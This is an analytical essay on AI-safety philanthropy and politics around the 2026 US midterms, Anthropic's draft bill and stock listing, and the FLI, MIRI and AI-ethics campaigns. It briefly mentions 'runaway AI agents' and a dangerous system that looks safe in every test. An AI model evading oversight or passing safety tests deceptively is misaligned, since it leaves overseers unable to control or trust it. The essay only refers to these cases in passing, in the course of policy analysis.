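Win rates are a poor guide to what super PACs accomplish. During the primaries, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won and two had not yet faced voters. Most of these candidates didn't need the help. White found that crypto and AI super PACs had spent in 105 contests whose outcome was never in doubt and only 44 competitive ones. Spending a small amount on a candidate who is sure to win may earn some goodwill, and it improves the super PAC's record.

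The industry did badly in competitive races. Gage lists three that Leading the Future entered in the general election, and its candidate lost all three. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it supported Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Estimates of the group's spending on the race range from $3.2 million, in the FEC records Gage used, to $4.8 million, reported by Stan. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) reports that in competitive races, most of the money from each industry went to candidates who lost.

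The Democrats Public First backed won, including Wiener, who will represent Pelosi's old district in Congress, but most of its Republicans lost. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that in Colorado, Larsen's group spent $977,000 helping Manny Rutinel through the Democratic primary, and Public First later spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Rutinel beat Evans. Safety money may have made the most difference in the Colorado primary, since primary voters can't rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates.

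The populists claimed a perfect record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's, which Gage counts as 11 out of 11. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so the 11 losses involved ten candidates. Nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effects of the spending and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

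Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails opposed, is the exception, because a Democratic wave doesn't explain his defeat. But he is only one case. Some Democrats had complained that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. He had reasons to want the opposite conclusion, since he edits Transformer, which is sympathetic to AI safety, and once ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This does not necessarily contradict Hashim, because a voter can care a lot about AI and still vote for the party she always votes for. The question also combined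 AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that AI influenced votes indirectly, by adding to worries about the economy and corruption.

The networks could hardly have decided many races in November. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

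Their effect on politicians' fears may have been larger. Leading the Future had hoped that candidates would avoid AI regulation rather than risk its attacks. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) notes that by October the group was spending $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Ron Conway, one of the group's large donors, regretted giving to it, according to a spokesman. Altman said publicly that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry now, and predicts a law in early 2027 that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Trump would still have to sign it. If he does, the labs' own warnings and a summer of incidents with runaway AI agents will deserve more credit than any super PAC.

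### When a lab pays for the safety side

Anthropic is both the largest known donor to the safety side and one of the companies that new laws would regulate. On 16 October 2026, less than three weeks before the election, Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress.

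Anthropic's draft would not require a licence for the people who evaluate models for danger. If companies can choose and pay their evaluators, as they do their financial auditors, a licence is one of the few ways to keep out lenient ones. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would bear the burden of proof, although the company would hold most of the evidence. The court requirement would also do little about Karnofsky's old worry, a dangerous system that looks safe in every test, because nobody could show a judge that such a system was an imminent threat.

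The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Leading the Future also wanted to override state laws, and had attacked Bores for helping to write one. But Anthropic was offering a federal safety law in exchange, whereas Hashim and Irwin describe the super PAC as willing to remove state laws without an equivalent national standard.

Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web. That could address one complaint, but it would leave the licensing and the court test unchanged.

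The draft as a whole can reasonably be defended. Republicans still controlled the White House and Congress in October, and a modest law that passed might have been more useful than a strict one that didn't, as SB 1047 and SB 53 had shown. But in 2024 Anthropic had also asked for limits on early enforcement in California, where Democrats had large majorities and the bill was going to pass anyway. In both cases it supported regulation in general but resisted giving officials the power to act before there was clear evidence of harm. Anthropic may sincerely think this is the best policy, since officials do make mistakes, but one would also expect this position from a company that has to release a new model every few months.

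The risk for donors is that the safety side adopts Anthropic's preferences as its own. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, a quarter of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's second $20 million could have brought its share to as much as 40%. Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees would be uncomfortable depending so much on one donor, even one with no product to regulate. Public First Action doesn't have to name its other donors, so outsiders can't tell how easily it could do without Anthropic. The best evidence of its independence would be a campaign for a bill that Anthropic opposed.

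*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two weeks after the election, California announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs, which go further than anything Wiener kept in SB 53. The same week, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, revised her federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to set a minimum standard for AI laws.

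## Public campaigns and the divide with AI ethics

FLI accepts no donations from governments or AI companies, including Anthropic. It is therefore better placed than Public First Action to campaign against a lab, and it has campaigned against all of them since 2023. MIRI now wants governments to stop anyone from building much more powerful AI. Open Philanthropy had chosen to partner with a lab, while FLI and MIRI try to force labs to change through outside pressure. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, pays for some of this work.

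### FLI's cryptocurrency gift

In its early years FLI was best known for passing Musk's money on to academics. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a large amount of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that had started as a joke. Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, revealed the size of the gift when FLI had only about two dozen employees. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts it more exactly at $665.8 million, twice what Open Philanthropy had given to the whole field by 2023. That was the coins' value on paper, and selling so many would have pushed their price down, so FLI probably ended up with less cash.

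According to Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Buterin's gift was unconditional, part of it serves as an endowment, and he has no role in FLI's decisions. FLI's auditors found that a single donor supplied 99% of its income in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* list $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, which is nearly all of that year's income. FLI's executive director sits on the foundation's board. The foundation presumably holds the endowment, in which case FLI is still living mostly on the money from 2021 rather than on a new large donation.

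FLI is also spending that money faster. Its expenses were $17.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, and $46.2 million in 2025. More than half of the 2025 total went to grants to other charities, and $5.8 million went to marketing and communications. FLI did no fundraising that year. Most campaign groups have to persuade many people to give them money and can learn from this whether anyone agrees with them, but FLI could continue for years even if nobody agreed with it.

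### Two appeals in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. Musk and Bengio signed the letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and none of their companies paused.

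Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of all three labs signed, along with hundreds of professors. Campos and Schiff think these signatures explain much of the news coverage, and they count the statement as a success for a movement unusually well connected in industry.

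The labs' leaders signed the May statement, which committed them to nothing, so they could keep training new models. The movement had won support from its allies in the industry without getting them to pause. The statement was still useful, because ministers and journalists could no longer dismiss the risk of extinction as something only outsiders worried about.

### MIRI argues for a halt

A week after FLI's letter, Yudkowsky published an essay in Time arguing that a pause was not enough. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

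MIRI took longer to reorganise around this view. In January 2024 it put policy and communications ahead of research, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

MIRI's change of position came largely from the pessimism about alignment it already held. That pessimism was a reason to start on the theory early when very capable AI seemed decades away. It became a reason to stop everyone from building such AI once the technology seemed close and the theory was nowhere near finished.

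MIRI's researchers have also drafted an international agreement to bring this about. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computing anyone could use to train a model, though people could keep using today's AI. Because the members would not trust each other, they would track advanced chips and check how they were used. They would also restrict research that made AI more dangerous, since better methods let developers build stronger models with the same number of chips, which would gradually make a fixed limit on computing ineffective.

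The restriction on research is the hardest part of the plan to enforce. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a building and a lot of electricity, but a few researchers working on a good idea are easy to hide. The treaty's computing limit can be lowered as methods improve, but it then covers more and more ordinary users. MIRI would say that the alternative is extinction. People who agree would think even a treaty that some researchers evade is worth having, while someone who puts the risk at 1% may object to the amount of surveillance it requires.

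### Tallinn's priorities

Tallinn's published funding priorities include certification for data centres, speed limits on computing, laws that make developers liable for harm, and labels on what AI produces. They also include committees that could veto dangerous projects and a means of switching AI off worldwide in an emergency.

In an online discussion, one critic told Tallinn that most of his list was too complicated. The critic argued that companies would find the loopholes and would ignore or restructure a veto committee, as they had other supposedly independent boards. The critic suggested paying for local coalitions to block new data centres instead. Tallinn thanked the critic, conceded that the list badly needed updating, and passed the comments on to the people drafting the update.

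The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows where some of Tallinn's money went. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. Tallinn chose how much weight to give each evaluator, software calculated grants from the weighted estimates, and he could make final adjustments. The round came to $34.33 million, more than the $10–20 million he had planned.

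The largest listed grant, about $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. MIRI and the AI Policy Institute, which polls voters about AI, each got $1.6 million, though most of MIRI's grant was a promise to match other donations. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were among the evaluators, but nearly all of the money came from a separate panel that included neither of them.

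Tallinn also gave $371,000 to AI Lab Watch, which assesses how labs handle safety, so he was paying for criticism of a company in which he had been the lead investor. He has described his policy roughly as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said that Moskovitz and FLI did much the same. FLI's rule about AI companies covers donations, so such investments would not break it. Tallinn argued that he gives more when he is richer, and that his donations matter most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should do best.

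The point about timing is clever, but a private company's shares are hard to sell, and if AI advanced fast enough, Tallinn might not be able to turn his into grants in time. He accepted this. Anthropic's listing should reduce the problem for anyone who still holds shares.

The harder objection is that investing signals approval. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to endorse its plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn said this concern had given him pause at the time, and that he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Soares. He invested anyway, and later did not think the world would obviously be better if he had refused. But he thought it plausible that investors with a reputation for caring about safety had helped Anthropic recruit.

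### What Henry Spira had

Campos and Schiff compare AI risk philanthropy with the animal and climate movements, and think it has a lot to learn from them. Their main example is Henry Spira, an American animal campaigner who spent very little money to change how large companies behaved.

Spira's best-known target was Revlon, which tested cosmetics by putting them in rabbits' eyes. He first talked to the company, which responded politely but changed nothing. In April 1980 he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement asking how many rabbits Revlon blinded for beauty's sake, and demonstrations followed. He kept talking to Revlon throughout and asked it to fund research into other ways of testing, which it could afford. By the end of the year Revlon had agreed to give Rockefeller University $750,000 for that research, and Spira could take the same request to its competitors.

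The method needs a threat that would hurt the company, a demand that would hurt it less, and someone inside who is willing to talk. AI risk donors had always had contacts inside the companies. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser sat on boards, and many of the people worried about AI were friends, housemates or relatives of the people building it. But in 2018, nobody at OpenAI had any reason to fear a demonstration.

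Campos and Schiff thought the second thing missing was a radical flank, meaning activists whose demands go much further than the mainstream's. Such activists can help moderates by making a modest request look reasonable, or by giving a company a reason to settle with the people who are easier to deal with. They can also do damage if the public or the government decides that the whole movement is extreme. Researchers still disagree about which effect is more common.

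Campos and Schiff trace both gaps to how the movement described its problem. Climate and animal campaigners presented theirs early on as social problems that ordinary people could help with by eating less meat or joining a march. The first AI risk organisations presented theirs as a technical problem for a small number of very clever people, which left little for anyone else to do. The movement also had no need to recruit the public because a few rich people funded it. Those funders had friends in the labs and sometimes owned shares in them, so they may have been reluctant to fund anything too hostile.

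This explains the years before 2023 well but is weaker as advice. Revlon could stop the tests that blinded rabbits and keep selling cosmetics. A lab that agrees to stop making its models more powerful gives up most of what its investors are paying for, and if it stops alone, its competitors carry on. Campaigners would need a far bigger threat than any Spira managed, or would have to start with demands that are easier to meet, such as letting in independent inspectors.

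### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The movement has since acquired a radical flank. In October 2025 FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Some people who had held off on earlier appeals for a pause signed this one. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, two such donors, who had been funding research on the risk for several years, explain their decision. They describe avoiding the danger from superintelligence and stopping global warming as the two conditions for any good future.

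By 2026 the labs were using milder versions of the same language. In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, the policy researcher Tim Fist says that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all recently supported having the option of a global slowdown or pause. None of their leaders would sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

This could be the radical flank effect, but Fist has a simpler explanation, that the labs think they are close to building AI that can design its own successors. That would frighten a company's managers even if nobody were campaigning. An option to slow down is also easy to support, as the one-sentence statement of 2023 was, because no lab has to slow down until all the others do.

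California's two bills fit the theory better. Wiener and his sponsors were hardly radicals, but their fight for SB 1047 had widened the debate to include stricter rules, and the much weaker SB 53 looked moderate afterward.

There is also evidence of the harmful effect. When Trump's officials attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" in 2026, they did not distinguish between people who wanted a treaty to ban superintelligence and people who wanted companies to report accidents. The officials might have grouped them together anyway, because one enemy is easier to fight than several, but a demand for airstrikes from within the movement makes this easier to do.

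The movement has made less progress towards a mass following, although public hostility to AI is now easy to find. Many Americans oppose data centres in their area, mainly because of electricity bills, and local opposition can cost a company substantial sums. This opposition is the closest thing to Spira's threat that anyone has found, but AI risk groups mostly didn't create it, and some don't want it. Leahy and Alfour argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, that banning new data centres in the United States would not deal directly with the danger and would still allow dangerous AI to be built. They want to prohibit superintelligence itself.

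They are right that residents who object to a noisy building in Ohio are not asking for a treaty, and a company can satisfy them by paying for its own power station. Spira, though, got his concession from Revlon by threatening its image, which had nothing to do with toxicology. A coalition could use local opposition similarly, offering to drop its objection to a site if the company let inspectors in. But the residents might still object, and the campaigners would then have promised something they could not deliver.

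### The objections from AI ethics

AI ethics researchers were already working on AI and might have supplied AI risk groups with activists and a popular cause. They study the harm that existing systems do, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, two of the best known, found that commercial facial-recognition software worked much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Their work helped persuade Amazon, IBM and others to pull back from the technology in 2020. Campos and Schiff call these researchers far more natural allies for AI risk groups than the industry, and say the AI risk movement has largely failed to form a coalition with them.

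There are personal reasons for the divide. Google forced Gebru out in December 2020 after telling her not to publish a paper on the dangers of large language models, though the company said she had resigned. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, some of her supporters asked why he had said nothing about her case. Hinton replied on television that her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his. By then Gebru had called for a "Slow AI" movement of her own, but she and her co-authors attacked FLI's pause letter for worrying about imaginary minds instead of the harm companies were already doing.

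Differences in funding made the resentment worse. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) reports that Gebru started her Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations and others. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League had received at least $1.9 million. These amounts together are slightly less than FLI spent on marketing in 2025.

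AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, makes a fuller version of the case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but reject treating superintelligence as inevitable. In their view, doing so replaces the question of which AI systems people want with the question of how to control one that is coming regardless.

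They also object to calculating expected loss by multiplying a disaster's probability by its size. If the size includes everybody who might ever live, even a tiny probability gives an enormous expected loss, larger than that of any present injustice. They point out that the probability itself comes from expert opinions about something that has never happened, rather than from observed frequencies. And because the calculation has no place for rights, it leaves out most people's idea of justice even though it looks neutral.

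Finally, these critics think talk of extinction suits the companies because it poses no financial risk to them. They lose no money if AI stays under control, and profits would no longer matter if it didn't. In the meantime, the critics argue, a lab can fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding accountability for what its products do today.

The point about inevitability is a fair criticism of donors who funded labs because they thought somebody would build the technology anyway. It doesn't apply to FLI or MIRI, whose campaigns assume that governments can prevent the technology from being built. The point about profits doesn't apply to them either, since a ban on more powerful models would cost the labs far more than a bias audit. The industry also fought SB 1047, which suggests that it did not find talk of catastrophe convenient.

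The arithmetic is a problem for arguments that depend on trillions of future people, but the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on them. About eight billion people are alive today, and a 1% chance that AI kills them all is an expected loss of 80 million lives. The case therefore depends almost entirely on whether 1% is a reasonable estimate. Loi and colleagues are right that nobody can measure this probability, but that doesn't make it zero, and anyone who wants to ignore the risk also has to judge how likely it is.

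Their best argument, which they admit needs more evidence, is that violations of rights weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with any large threat. They think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as an AI with the wrong goals, and that it gets much less attention because it is harder to model.

### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

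Loi and colleagues say that speculation about disaster "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today", but they cite no measurement of this. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which already concerned them more than catastrophe did.

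This is good evidence about readers, but not about a senator with one afternoon a week for AI or a foundation with a fixed budget, which matter more to the ethics researchers' complaint.

The pattern of giving suggests that AI risk philanthropy diverted little money from AI ethics. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that the foundations most concerned about AI's harmful effects tended to have no connection with the technology industry. Moskovitz and Tuna's main alternatives to AI risk were malaria, farm animals and pandemics, so Gebru's institute would probably have no more money if they had never heard of AI risk.

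Official attention is harder to judge. Campos and Schiff say that the ethics movement has been unusually successful at getting its concerns into policy documents, and Biden's executive order had a section on civil rights as well as the one on powerful models that RAND helped to draft. California's SB 53, by contrast, is almost entirely about catastrophic risk, but it is unclear whether legislators would otherwise have spent that effort on discrimination.

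### Attempts at cooperation

Researchers have suggested for years that the two groups work together, and Campos and Schiff summarise several of the proposals. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas wanted the groups to look for policies that both would support, even for different reasons. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone thought "short-term" and "long-term" were bad labels because they combine several separate disagreements, such as how certain a harm has to be before anyone works on it and whether only extreme harms count. Neither label fits someone who cares about a harm that is uncertain, close in time and moderately bad.

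Stix and Maas's idea is more practical. An independent auditor with access to a company's models can test whether they discriminate and whether they help users make biological weapons, and a whistleblower law protects an employee who reports either problem. One of SB 1047's three sponsors worked mostly on incomes and corporate power, so a coalition of this kind had already nearly won in 2024.

A larger coalition, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, now has more than 50 member organisations. FLI's Anthony Aguirre helped to found it with Frank McCourt, a businessman who campaigns for people to control their own data. Its steering committee includes FLI, Bengio's former institute Mila, and the Omidyar Network, which was funding work on privacy and regulation in 2023. The members say they want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", which is broad enough for all of them to accept. A bill that set strong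 rules on catastrophic risk in return for overriding state laws on bias would show how much they agree.

Tallinn's 2025 grant round had a separate panel for fairness, whose evaluators included Irene Solaiman and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, both of whom have worked on AI's social effects. He expected the fairness panel and the "freedom" panel to recommend $2–4 million each, but the fairness panel recommended $1.8 million and the freedom panel recommended $14 million. The fairness panel's choices included $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, but its largest grant went to GovAI, which already had many supporters among AI risk donors.

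That might mean few good fairness projects applied, or that AI ethics researchers don't want money from an early investor in Anthropic. The fund has kept the fairness panel for 2026, and *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* adds separate rounds for climate change and animal welfare, worth $2–4 million each.

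## Company wealth returning as donations

Tallinn's 2025 round gave away $34 million, mostly from one early investor. In November 2026, Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its 5,300 employees rich. The company, its founders and its staff have promised to donate shares worth roughly $248 billion at the listing price, about 750 times what Open Philanthropy had given to AI risk by 2023. Very little of this has reached a working charity, and nobody has said how much will go to AI risk.

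### How a share becomes a grant

Labs pay their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees earn them over several years. An engineer who leaves early keeps only the shares that have vested. While the company is private, she can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale to investors. Once the company lists on a stock exchange, she can sell them there, but employees and early investors normally agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price.

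When the lock-up ends, she can give shares away. Donors often give shares rather than cash, because selling the shares first would mean paying tax on the gain. She could set up a private foundation, which has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year. A simpler choice is a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that takes legal ownership of the shares, sells them and makes grants on her recommendation. She gets her tax deduction when she donates the shares, and the fund has no legal deadline for granting the money.

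A headline figure for charitable giving can therefore refer to money pledged, transferred or spent. Pledged shares still belong to the donor, who may change her mind. She cannot get transferred shares back, but they may sit in an account for years before they fund any work. The estate of Paul Allen, Microsoft's co-founder, paid out a $3.1 billion bequest seven years after he died, according to The Conversation's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). A pledge can also disappear altogether, as it did for the FTX Future Fund's grantees.

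Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 18 November by selling shares at $83 each. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and fell to $87.64 two sessions later (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, unless Anthropic's first-quarter results trigger an earlier release. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell some of their shares.

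### What Anthropic and its people have promised

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | Who holds the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | a subsidiary that Anthropic owns |
| Employees' pledges | about $20 billion | employees, or their donor-advised funds |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | about $46 billion | Anthropic, until it matches a gift |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | the founders |

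The two middle rows are TechCrunch estimates, reported by Canelakes and adjusted here to the listing price. Together the four promises cover a little under 18% of the company, so Anthropic's claim of "roughly 20%" is about right.

Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October and put 5% of its shares into it for good causes, but it still controls them. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic's board decides what it pays out until the board approves some other arrangement. The board can also sell the shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a close reading of the announcement and the stock market filing, notes that Anthropic's accounts don't treat the shares as outstanding while the subsidiary holds them.

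Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company avoided the usual charitable form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as donations to non-profits and direct payments to groups of people. This is an advantage if AI puts many people out of work and cash is the quickest way to help them. But an independent charity would have directors with a legal duty to its purpose, while Anthropic's fund so far has only Anthropic's own directors. The company has promised to publish more about how it will run the fund.

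The board may add up to another 2% of the company each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from $83. The first milestone is $124.50, which is 42% above the price on 23 November. To meet a milestone, the shares must close above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and the board can still decline to add more.

The employees' scheme is older and has firmer rules. About half the staff take part. Anthropic adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must come from longer-serving employees. They joined when Anthropic was smaller and less famous, and they are probably more likely than recent hires to care about AI risk, though nobody has published a survey of where they want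 the money to go.

A three-for-one match gives employees a strong reason to donate, because an employee who pledges $1 million of shares directs $4 million to charity. Other shareholders bear the cost, because each matching share slightly dilutes their stakes. Anthropic recorded a $541 million expense for the match in 2025, about 4% of its operating costs.

The founders' promise is the largest and the least certain. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In the filing, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when or to whom they will give. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at $79.4 billion in October, using the price from Anthropic's last private funding round. Less than a month later the same shares were worth $112 billion, though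 the founders had made no further donations.

Founders of other companies often keep their shares because giving them away would mean losing control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Sataua notes that each founder can give away 98% of his or her ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast those votes. (The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects most of the board.) The special share makes the founders' pledge easier to keep, and it means that their gifts will transfer little control of the company.

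Charities that receive shares may get even less say than other small shareholders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two of them have signed irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote their shares. The practical effect is small because the founders could outvote them anyway, but the two charities cannot vote even to register an objection.

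### Where the first money went

Anthropic has already pledged $50 million to non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help poor and homeless people, and a firefighters' toy programme. The company has also committed $200 million to studying and easing AI's effects on jobs. Another $150 million is for Claude Corps, which pays people early in their careers to work at non-profits and help those organisations use AI. Each host organisation gets $10,000 and free Claude credits, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the programme also finds Anthropic new users.

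None of the $400 million is mainly for reducing catastrophic risk. Anthropic says this is because it does its safety research inside the company, since that work also has commercial value. The Public Benefit Fund is meant for other things, and the only example Anthropic discusses at length is workers who lose their jobs. The fund could still pay for outside safety research, but a donor who expects it to provide $70 billion for AI risk has misunderstood its purpose.

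Employees and founders can choose where to give, and many charities outside AI risk want their money. Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, found charities already talking to prospective donors at the labs, and expected effective altruism's influence among AI researchers to favour unusual causes. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a supply of cheap phones so that recipients can receive payments. Pollard quotes the Treasury secretary as saying that at least one Anthropic founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

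### The OpenAI Foundation

Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Unlike Anthropic's fund, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a charity, and it already owns its shares outright.

The Foundation is the original OpenAI charity under a new name. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. That was almost a thousand times the cash donors had given, though Microsoft and other investors paid for nearly everything that made OpenAI valuable.

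The Foundation said it would put $25 billion into curing diseases and "AI resilience", which includes protection against AI's dangers, but gave no deadline. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is less than 1% of its stake's value at the restructuring, whereas a private foundation would have to pay out about 5%. Its first large round of grants, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 community non-profits for purposes that included teaching people about AI and widening economic opportunity, but not reducing catastrophic risk.

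The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so it formally has more power than any outside donor. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when it took its present form. As charity directors, they would have to decide whether to fund research that embarrassed a company they also ran. Christiano is a partial exception because he is only an observer at the company, but he has just one vote at the Foundation.

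### Forty billion dollars a year

Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or about 6.5% of the $617 billion that Americans gave in 2025. According to Stan, he compared this with the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. His figure is a model projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI completing their listings.

In May, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, had published a similar estimate of at least $37 billion a year. Her post circulated widely and Berger may well have used it, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

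The donations promised at Anthropic, valued at the listing price, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake, at its 2025 value, total about $378 billion. Spending $40 billion a year would require paying out nearly 11% of that total annually, more than twice the rate for private foundations. If the OpenAI stake has since doubled in value, the rate would still be 8%. Berger's figure could still be right, because the total leaves out OpenAI's employees, other labs and outside investors, and because shares may keep rising. At a 5% rate, the two sources would provide $19–25 billion a year, assuming every founder keeps a nonbinding promise.

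Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, because they think the technology could soon bring either disaster or great prosperity. Moskovitz and Tuna are already speeding up their giving, which shows that such donors can act on this belief, though they had more than a decade of experience as donors.

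If one per cent of the $40 billion a year went to AI risk, the field would receive $400 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy had given it in total by 2023. Finding enough people and organisations able to use the money well may be harder than raising it.

### Spending much larger sums

Coefficient Giving has begun making much larger grants. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a research non-profit, more than five times the 2017 grant to OpenAI. With that much money, Resolution can pay for computing and salaries that EleutherAI and most university teams never could. The grant also makes it very dependent on one funder. To get no more than half its income from Coefficient Giving, as many grantees prefer, Resolution would have to raise another $160 million elsewhere.

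Existing groups can absorb only so much grant money, and Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to start new ones. Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives on problems that "no one owns".

This is a form of active grantmaking. Most funders choose among the applications they receive. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes funders whose staff instead identify a gap, write a proposal for an organisation to fill it, and try to persuade somebody to run it. Karnofsky's staff did something similar when they helped Russell start his centre, but Russell already had his own research programme. A founder who takes on a funder's idea along with its money will find it harder to tell the funder that the idea isn't working.

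The method addresses a real shortage. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, said that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A new charity needs a leader, staff, accounts and a plan before it can usefully spend $10 million, and the end of Anthropic's lock-up will not provide these. If funders wait until mid-2027 to look for founders, they will probably have to choose between leaving money idle and giving it to weak projects.

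New donors also need help choosing what to fund. Few Anthropic engineers have assessed a grant application, and Coefficient Giving's staff already advise many of the field's other donors. Lightcone Commons, a platform built by the organisation that runs LessWrong, lets funders rely on evaluators with good records and split the cost of projects that several of them want to support. Donors commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time. That should attract nervous donors, but a charity can't hire somebody for three years with funding that may stop next month. Lightcone Commons' first round of grants is already decided, so donors can see what the evaluators chose.

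### What happens if the shares fall

If AI shares lose 80% of their value and everything else keeps its price, a funder with a fraction *s* of its assets in AI shares loses 0.8*s* of its total assets. A funder with a quarter of its assets in AI shares loses 20%, and one with three-quarters loses 60%.

Grants to new projects can fall much further than that, because the funder has already promised some of its budget. For example, a funder with $10 billion that spends 10% of its assets each year might have promised $500 million of next year's budget to existing grantees.

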